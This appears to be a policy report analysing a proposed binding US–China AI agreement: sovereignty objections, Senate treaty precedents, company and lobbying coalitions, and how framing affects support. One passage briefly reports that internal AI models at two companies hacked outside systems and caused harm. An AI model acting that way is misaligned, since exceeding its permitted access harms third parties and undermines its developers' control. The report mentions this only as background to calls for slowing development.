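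The treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this claim. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not leave until 2019. Until then, by its own account, it kept to limits that Russia was breaking. Defenders of arms control can reply that the United States was free to act sooner, because international law lets a country suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side.

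The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that countries need agreements they can verify because they may not trust each other. According to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that work on software and hardware for verification is under way. He also warned countries not to cede their sovereignty to AI companies or their models. Supporters of an agreement could build on this warning to argue that Americans may lose control of their future without one, but that would not make the cap any easier to verify.

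### Commitments that voters cannot undo

Opponents also fear that officials will make commitments that later voters cannot change. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden not to join a pandemic agreement under negotiation at the World Health Organization, and said any such agreement should be a treaty requiring the Senate's consent. Otherwise a president could bind the country without a vote, and Congress might then be unable to change the policy without putting the United States in breach.

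Presidents can usually end such commitments, however. On 7 January 2026, Trump directed agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations without asking Congress. The ease of leaving is a good answer to fears about losing control, though it will not reassure foreign governments.

The option to withdraw does not resolve this objection for the 2025 draft, because the draft requires a departing country to give up its larger chip clusters. Even if American voters elected a president who opposed the agreement, leaving it could mean destroying much of the country's AI industry.

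### Two conventions the Senate did not approve

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 sets rules for navigation, fishing and the seabed. President Reagan refused to sign it, mainly because of its rules on deep-sea mining. An International Seabed Authority would administer those rules. Negotiators rewrote them in 1994, dropping a requirement for mining companies to share technology and guaranteeing the United States a seat on the authority's council. President Clinton then sent the convention to the Senate.

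The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but neither approval led to a floor vote. In 2012 military leaders, oil companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the convention, but by July 34 Republican senators had declared their opposition, enough to defeat a treaty. Many objected that the International Seabed Authority would distribute payments from oil and gas production far offshore, which could reach 7 per cent of a site's output. Supporters answered that the US seat on the authority would let the United States block any plan for distributing the money. In July 2025 a senator introduced another resolution urging ratification, listed in GovInfo's *Treaties and Agreements*, but the full Senate has still not voted on the convention.

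Industry support usually helps a treaty, but here it was not enough. An AI agreement would probably have less industry support, at least if it capped compute.

The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* records that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention by 13 votes to 6 in July 2012, with three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations. One declaration stated that existing US law already met the convention's requirements, and another condition prevented anyone from enforcing the convention directly in US courts. On 4 December the full Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the required two-thirds.

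Sovereignty was the opponents' main argument, but it was not the only reason for the defeat. In September, 36 Republican senators had signed a letter refusing to vote for any treaty in the session after the November election, according to PolitiFact. Those 36 votes were enough to block the convention. But timing was probably not the whole explanation either, because the committee approved the convention again in July 2014, before that year's election, and the full Senate never took it up.

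### The Trump administration's position

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI (Axios, 2025). The next day the UN launched an annual dialogue on AI governance, which cannot make binding rules. Kratsios repeated the US position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

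Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, vowing to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). But he also said that people must manage AI's bad elements very carefully (Anadolu, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, 2026). According to China's account of his meeting with Xi, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

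These statements are easier to reconcile if the administration objects mainly to global institutions, not to deals between governments. It has reached several understandings with China on AI. The withdrawals of January 2026 only partly fit this reading. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) accuses many of the 66 bodies of promoting "global governance" at the expense of US sovereignty. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the UN climate convention, the International Law Commission and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. It leaves out the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites, which are the closest models for an AI inspectorate, but Trump wrote in the same memorandum that his review was continuing.

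Some members of Congress want to make such commitments harder to enter. Bills introduced in 2025 would require the Senate's consent to any pandemic agreement reached through the World Health Organization, and one would suspend US funding for the organisation until the Senate consented. The No Climate Treaties Act, introduced three weeks after the January withdrawals, would require the Senate's consent before the United States entered or re-entered any international climate agreement, according to Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), so a later president could not rejoin without it. None of these bills appears to have become law. A similar law on AI would rule out approval by ordinary legislation and raise the number of votes needed in the Senate from 60 to 67.

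### Which promises provoke the objection most

| Promise in the example agreement | Main complaint about sovereignty | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | Foreign officials would enter private American property and see company secrets | Very strong |
| Training-compute cap | Outsiders could tighten a limit on American companies while China secretly exceeded it | Strong |
| Shared model testing | An international body could decide whether an American model was safe | Strong if compulsory, weak if voluntary |
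| Human control of major military force | US commanders might obey a limit that a rival ignored | Moderate, but weak for nuclear launches |
| Chip denial to non-parties | An international body could have to approve American chip sales | Weak, unless the agreement covers domestic sales |
| Incident alerts | The government would have to tell a rival about American failures | Weak |

Inspection is the easiest part of an agreement to attack because a senator could use all four claims against it and voters can easily picture Chinese officials walking through a data centre in Texas. But many senators worry both about cheating, which should make them want more inspection, and about foreign officials, which should make them want less. Negotiators can therefore seldom ease one worry without making the other worse, and any protection they win for American companies will probably apply to Chinese companies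 too.

### Design answers and what they cost

The most direct way to keep foreign officials out of American data centres is for the United States and China each to inspect their own and exchange the results. This removes most of the objection to inspection, but the United States would have to trust Chinese inspectors to report China's compliance accurately. The arms agreements of 1972 avoided foreign inspectors by relying on each side's satellites, which could count missile silos. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Sensors that both countries had checked might show this, if engineers could make them hard to tamper with.

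The two governments could also settle problems in a joint commission instead of creating a standing secretariat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. No international official would then have power over Americans, but the governments would have no neutral experts to establish the facts. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that it considered a violation of that treaty. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989, and a six-year delay would be far too long in a dispute about AI training.

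A veto would let the United States block any change to the rules. China would presumably demand one too, and could use it to block reductions in the compute cap as algorithms improved. If the veto also covered inspections, either country could block a visit to a site where it was cheating. Negotiators could limit the veto to rule changes, but then the United States could not refuse an inspection either. A veto might also win fewer votes than negotiators hoped, since the blocking power offered in the Law of the Sea Convention did not satisfy the treaty's 34 opponents.

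An exit clause with short notice, such as the four months Finke proposes, would let a newly elected president end the agreement quickly, but it would also make the cap less reliable. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A country leaving an AI agreement could move faster, because data centres built to run permitted models could start training a larger one as soon as the notice period ended. The 2025 draft's rule on chip clusters guards against this, but American opponents would find that term the hardest to accept.

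## Companies, campaign groups and money for and against a binding agreement

Private companies own most of the chips, models and data centres that an AI agreement would restrict. Few of them have reason to support or oppose all six promises in the example agreement, because the promises would affect each company in different ways. Incident alerts would barely affect a chipmaker, but a compute cap could cost it a large part of its sales.

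### What each group would gain or lose

The table gives the likely effects on nine groups, judging by what they sell or campaign for.

| Group | Incident alerts | Shared testing | Human control of force | Chip denial to non-parties | Compute cap | Data-centre inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Small cost, some embarrassment | Gain if rivals face the same tests | Little effect | Gain: fewer foreign rivals | Large loss, smaller if rivals stop too | Trade secrets at risk |
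| Chipmakers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Lose sales outside; may gain sales to members | Lose sales of training chips | Pressure to build tracking into chips |
| Cloud firms | Some reporting | Little effect | Little effect | Fewer sites abroad | Lose training customers | Disruption at their own sites |
| Open-model companies and investors | Small cost | Delays before release | Little effect | Fewer users abroad able to run models | Loss only for the largest models | Cost if they own large clusters |
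| Defence contractors | Little effect | Possible delays | Lose sales if the rule is strict | Little effect | Loss if it covers military models | Military secrets at risk |
| Unions | Small gain | Gain if tests cover harm to workers | Not a priority | Little effect | Slower job losses, fewer construction jobs | Little effect |
| Religious groups | Small gain | Small gain | Main gain | Little effect | Gain for those who fear superintelligence | Little effect |
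| Safety organisations | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain: harder to evade the cap | Main gain | Needed to check the cap |
| National-security groups | Gain early warning | May reveal US abilities | Loss if China cheats | Gain, unless China gets chips as a member | Lose the US lead unless China complies | See Chinese sites, expose American ones |

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an agreement to slow it. The signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

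Both companies later endorsed the statement, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank. Each had disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked outside systems. They stopped training new models for a time and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and Pachocki wrote in favour of coordinating to slow development as needed, but neither company adopted a formal pause.

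Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

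Amodei is cautious about what China might accept, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. He thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, but that it would be hard to give a global model-testing body any enforcement power. He thinks a limit on how fast AI can improve its own successors, modelled on the American-Soviet SALT arms talks, might just be possible. A full pause seems unlikely to him any time soon.

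Amodei comes closest to supporting a binding agreement in his comparison to SALT, the talks that produced the two binding agreements of 1972. But he has not asked the president to negotiate a particular text. He also prefers to require proof that a model with certain dangerous abilities is safe before its release, rather than set a cap like the one in the example agreement. He thinks companies could get around limits on training compute more easily.

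His second essay, published on 30 November, does ask for binding rules, but in US law. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Congress would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait and has delayed one training run by six weeks.

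Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants international coordination on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on China. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects that the American lead is too short for a domestic slowdown to make AI safe. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.

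OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, replied "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Parekh also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters. None of them appears to have endorsed a binding agreement with China. Two days later, Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". By 17 September, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea again.

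Critics doubt that the leading company should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit on every company could help preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can read that as self-interest, but keeping a commercial advantage is also the main reason a company might accept a limit.

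### Nvidia's position on chip limits

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the most prominent opponent of slowing AI development. In September he urged companies to continue at full speed (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), but added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). A few weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

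Huang also argues that companies can safely let AI improve itself if they test each product before release, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Such tests do not address the concern raised by the July incidents, in which models caused harm while companies were still using them internally.

Nvidia has fought limits on chip sales for longer. In May 2025 Huang called the US export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He argued that the controls had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, calls the alternative to strict controls "flood the zone", in which the United States would sell its technology everywhere and make it the world standard.

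National-security groups mostly take the opposite view. David Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute is likely to decide the AI race and that export controls help keep China's chips behind. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended stronger enforcement. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on the compute available to Chinese laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports the three chip bills in the defence package.

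Another dispute concerns what information chips should report. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that one of those bills, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks within 180 days and make exporters report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because attackers could exploit them. Location checks need not include kill switches or backdoors, but an agreement that used chips to enforce a cap would revive his objection.

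Even so, Nvidia could gain from one version of the example agreement. If China joined and the United States then relaxed its own controls, Nvidia would recover a huge market in return for giving up some smaller ones outside the agreement. Supporters of the chip bills in Congress would fight any such deal.

### Campaign groups, churches and unions

Safety organisations are the main supporters of a binding limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for American Progress asks for much less. Before the September talks, it proposed five steps, none of which would need a vote in Congress: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a serious threat, a working group,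 open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

Pope Francis went further than any of the large companies when he urged countries, in his message for 1 January 2024, to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in favour of powerful AI tools but against autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody can control. Their support could matter to Republican senators whom safety organisations seldom reach, although they also wanted the United States to win the AI race.

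Unions have focused on jobs and working conditions. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, launched a campaign for state laws to protect workers from harmful uses of AI. Its members' interests differ on a compute cap, because slower AI progress might protect office jobs but would mean less work for the electricians who build data centres.

Defence companies have the most at stake in the promise to keep weapons under human control. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argues that a weapon able to tell a school bus from a tank is morally better than a landmine that cannot. He could accept a rule that a person must authorise an operation, but a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would threaten part of his business.

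### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million, Anthropic $720,000 and Nvidia $640,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each raised their spending to roughly $3 million in 2025. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, and companies do not have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each issue. The totals therefore cannot show how much money has gone into supporting or opposing an agreement with China.

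AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

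The table shows the main contests for which Stan and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, give figures.

| Contest | AI money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R); White counts nearly $4.1 million | Graham lost |
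| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
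| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats. By late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. A committee that backs 45 certain winners and five losers in close races can advertise a 90 per cent win rate without having changed any result.

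A low win rate can mislead too. Democrats won most of the close races that attracted AI money in November, so the Republicans the committees backed there might have lost regardless of what they spent. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats.

Money can influence members of Congress without changing who wins elections. For example, a senator might drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. Spending can also defeat an opponent but achieve little, as when Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. An agreement with China does not appear to have been the deciding issue in any of these contests.

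### When an industry comes to favour an international rule

Companies usually oppose an international rule that would add to their costs. They have more reason to support a rule if they already bear its cost at home, or if it would restrict their competitors more than it restricts them. Chemical and refrigerant makers, for example, supported earlier treaties partly to protect their exports.

Bribery law shows how the change can happen. In 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that European rivals could still pay bribes and, in some countries, deduct them from their taxes. In 1988 Congress narrowed the law and asked the president to seek an agreement with other wealthy countries. They signed a convention against bribery in 1997, and the Senate approved it in July 1998.

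AI developers now face a milder version of the same situation. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The domestic costs alone have not led these companies to press Washington to place the same duties on Chinese rivals. Leading the Future's donors have instead tried to have Congress override the state laws, since removing rules at home is easier than persuading China to adopt them. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

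The donors may change their approach if the new Democratic Congress refuses to override state AI laws. Developers would then have more reason to want common international rules on incident reports and testing, because state laws would already require most of that work. But these duties cost little compared with training a frontier model, so companies may accept them without lobbying for any change.

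State laws create no similar reason to support a compute cap, because no state limits the size of a training run. Developers would have to want the cap because it restrained their rivals. They do have a grievance about Chinese competition, since the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June but exempted Chinese open models from its review of new systems. But the Center for American Progress reports that American technology companies objected when officials considered acting against those Chinese models. Many American businesses use them, so a rule that helped Anthropic against its competitors could raise costs for its potential customers.

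### The likely coalitions

Incident alerts and shared testing could attract Anthropic, OpenAI, safety organisations, churches and some national-security groups. Unions might join if the tests covered harm to workers. A binding compute cap has much narrower support, from safety organisations, some religious leaders and some AI company employees, but no large company so far. Nvidia, Leading the Future's investors and open-model companies would probably oppose the cap. Many of the China hawks who fight Nvidia over chip exports would also oppose it, because they do not trust China to comply. Cloud firms and defence contractors would have their own reasons to oppose inspections.

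OpenAI could end up on either side, since Altman has endorsed slowing down while Brockman funds the network that opposes regulation. Microsoft and Google, which both develop models and rent out data centres, might tolerate a cap on training if customers running existing models kept those data centres full. Nvidia might support an agreement that reopened the Chinese market, but such an agreement would probably lose Anthropic's support. Amodei wants to slow down and to keep advanced chips from China, a combination that Beijing may reject.

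## Presenting the agreement as arms control, trade or technology cooperation

Who supports or opposes an AI agreement will depend partly on what kind of agreement they think it is. A president could present one with China as arms control, trade or technology cooperation. The choice affects how the agreement sounds to voters, and it also tends to affect which negotiators and committees are involved and which legal form seems normal.

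| | Arms control | Trade | Technology cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main committees | Senate Foreign Relations, House Foreign Affairs, both Armed Services committees | Senate Finance, House Ways and Means; Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs for export controls | Senate Commerce, House Science |
| Usual negotiators | State Department, with military and intelligence advisers | US Trade Representative, joined by the Treasury for China | White House science office, State Department |
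| Main statutes | 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act | Trade acts, Export Control Reform Act | 22 U.S.C. 2656d, National AI Initiative Act |
| Usual legal form | Treaty for weapons limits; executive agreement for hotlines and warnings | Congressional-executive agreement for large deals; executive agreement or nonbinding text for others | Executive agreement or nonbinding memorandum |
| Likely opponents | Members who expect China to cheat | Members who fear concessions on chips | Members who oppose research ties with China |

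The label does not change what the law requires. A promise that limits US forces in a militarily significant way falls under the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act even if the president calls it trade. Describing a cap on compute as a trade measure would not revive the expired fast-track procedure for trade agreements.

The president also cannot choose the committee. Every treaty goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and both houses refer bills by subject, so a ban on large training runs would concern their commerce committees whatever the agreement is called. But the label influences what officials put in the package. If they add tariff cuts, the tax and trade committees will want to review them. The Senate usually sends a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, so enough tariff provisions could change which committee leads work on the bill.

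### Arms control and the Soviet comparison

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China. He argued that Trump and Xi must make an agreement to keep AI under human control, as Reagan and Gorbachev had made an arms agreement to prevent nuclear war (Common Dreams, *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*, 2026). The 17 Democratic senators who wrote to Trump that month also cited American-Soviet nuclear limits.

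Presenting the agreement as arms control reminds people that bitter rivals can make a deal, but it also sets a demanding standard for verification. The 1987 treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev abolished a class of missiles, and each country stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other. Those inspectors could count missiles, but opponents of a compute cap would ask what inspectors could count in a data centre, where the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

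Calling the agreement arms control would give senators a formal way to ask whether the United States could verify Chinese compliance. Under 22 U.S.C. 2577, the secretary of state must report to Congress on how well the United States can verify any arms control agreement it concludes. Another section requires a yearly report on whether other countries are complying. If the State Department could not say that it would detect a secret Chinese training run, senators who distrust China could cite its report against the agreement. Supporters of a cap on AI training may accept this risk, since senators would demand proof of Chinese compliance whatever the president called the agreement.

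An arms-control label does not always lead to a treaty vote, however. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea were both executive agreements. Neither went to the Senate as a treaty or relied on inspectors. An agreement on AI incident alerts would closely resemble both.

Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey asked Trump to get Xi's commitment that humans would control nuclear launches, IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) reports. That promise could also be presented as arms control.

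### Trade and the Treasury-led talks

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. They discussed AI alongside critical minerals and a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, adds that they discussed how to get a planned Board of Trade working.

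AI seems to have ended up on the trade agenda because Bessent and Greer were already dealing with China. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a senior official calling them "the point guys on China". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting earlier that month.

This arrangement has worked better than the separate AI talks of 2024, which never reached a second round. Bessent and He could take up AI at meetings they were already holding. Trade negotiators also have more to offer each other, and a way to respond to small violations. If China stopped sending incident alerts, for example, the United States could withdraw a tariff concession without ending the whole agreement. Tariffs would be a much weaker deterrent against breaking a compute cap, because a secret lead in AI could be worth far more than the lost trade.

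The Treasury controls few of the agencies that would carry out an AI agreement. It administers sanctions and restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, while the Commerce Department issues chip licences and houses the government's centre for testing models. The Pentagon would have to carry out the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November.

Treasury officials testify most often before the committees that handle tax, trade and banking, so members who oversee treaties and weapons may learn the details late. The Treasury cannot bypass the State Department entirely, because the Case-Zablocki Act requires agencies to consult the secretary of state before they conclude a binding agreement.

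The main risk of presenting the agreement as a trade deal is that negotiators will give up security controls for economic gains. The suspension of the affiliates rule after the Busan meeting is an example. On the eve of Xi's state visit, Chuck Schumer called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" to China, Roll Call reported. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

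Trade deals can also strengthen controls. The deal that the United States and Britain announced in May 2025 included cooperation on export controls and investment security, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*. But the two countries were coordinating restrictions on others, whereas China is the target of the restrictions and will ask for their removal in talks.

A trade label would not necessarily please Republican voters either. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, reported in *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 59 per cent of Republicans favoured broad reductions in trade with China, compared with 21 per cent of Democrats.

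### The technology memoranda with allies

In autumn 2025 the United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, signed the two Asian deals. All three are nonbinding, and none went to Congress for a vote.

Neither the British nor the Japanese text commits any money. Under each, either government can leave on 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on another date. Under both, national AI institutes plan to work together on measuring what models can do. The British text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, also mentions exchanging staff.

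The governments combined trade and security aims in these deals. The deal with Japan, published in "The World and Japan" Database as *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), includes promises of "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" for technology and of more AI exports. South Korea agreed to work on reducing "operational burdens" for technology companies, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025).

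Of the six promises in the example agreement, only shared testing clearly appears in the British and Japanese memoranda, and neither memorandum requires any company to submit a model. The Japanese promise on protection measures is similar to chip denial but weaker. Neither text sets up incident alerts or limits what the signatory governments do with AI. A similar memorandum with China would be easy to sign, but a president could use it to claim progress without resolving any of the difficult questions.

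The British deal also shows how a trade dispute can interrupt technology cooperation. Under its third section, the memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on the separate trade deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended the memorandum out of frustration with British rules on food, industrial goods and digital services, according to Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). None of these complaints concerned the testing of AI models.

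By October 2026 the two governments had only partly revived the deal and still disagreed about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). The Japanese memorandum has no link to a trade deal, so drafters can leave one out. Leaving it out of an agreement with China would remove an easy excuse for suspending AI talks, though either side could still walk away.

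Presenting an agreement as defence cooperation brings in other agencies, even when the partner is the same. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, announced in September 2026, between offices in the British and US defence ministries. The State Department's under secretary for economic affairs leads Pax Silica, a pact on supply chains for chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its 2026 summit, according to Britain News' *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026), and China was not among them.

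### How the six promises fit each label

| Promise | As arms control | As trade | As technology cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Good fit, like the Moscow hotline | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Shared model testing | Partial fit, as a way to check compliance | Partial fit, as a product standard | Best fit, if voluntary |
| Human control of major military force | Best fit | Left out | Left out |
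| Chip denial to non-parties | Good fit, as a way to stop the spread of a dangerous technology | Good fit, but easy to bargain away | Weak fit, as a general intention |
| Training-compute cap | Best fit, though most models are not weapons | Poor fit | Left out |
| Data-centre inspection | Best fit | Unusual, but possible | Left out |

The arms control label covers the most promises, including the three that a technology memorandum would leave out. It is also the most likely to create obstacles for promises that could otherwise go ahead with little attention. A senator might ignore an exchange of testing methods between two science agencies but demand proof of compliance if the president called it an arms control agreement.

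Trade agreements can provide for inspections. The 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada lets a panel seek access to individual factories when one government accuses another of allowing labour abuses there. However, the usual penalty is the loss of trade benefits for the factory's goods. A developer that trains a model for its own use may export nothing, so this penalty would have little effect.

### Whether wording changes public support

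No one seems to have published an experiment in which the same AI agreement is described to some participants as arms control, to others as trade and to the rest as technology cooperation. Studies of related questions have had mixed results.

The closest evidence is a 2018 survey experiment of 2,000 Americans, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some respondents read a message urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Others read a warning that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, either alone or with an appeal to common humanity. None of the messages changed support for cooperating with China much. With the warning alone, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 per cent. Warning of an arms race may therefore reduce support for competing with China without increasing support for an agreement.

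Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between hypothetical rules for AI. Across the seven countries, people preferred international to national rules by about three percentage points, but American respondents showed no clear preference. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing. That might favour an arms-control label, but the warfare result combines all seven countries.

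*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 71 per cent supported compulsory safety testing before release and 59 per cent supported national-security testing by the government. Support for national-security testing was lower in both parties, at 65 rather than 72 per cent among Republicans and 56 rather than 72 per cent among Democrats. But the two questions described different policies, so the gap may have little to do with the national-security label. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of export controls and less supportive of coordinating standards with allies.

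Some conservative men in focus groups worried that the United States would regulate itself while nothing restrained China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is, but their responses suggest that such voters may care more about whether China is bound than about what the agreement is called.

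Labels have had clearer effects in other policy areas. In 2010 the psychologists David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber reported an experiment in which 898 Americans chose between products, some of which carried a charge for carbon emissions. Republicans and independents were less willing to pay the charge when it was called a tax than when it was called an offset, while Democrats responded similarly to both. Unlike the participants, however, voters judging an agreement with China would hear opponents attack the label.

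### When Congress rejects the label

Congress generally lets the president describe an agreement as he likes if the agreement requires little of American companies or the armed forces. For example, Congress did not insist on approving the Moscow hotline. It is more likely to object when members think the description would take an important decision away from them.

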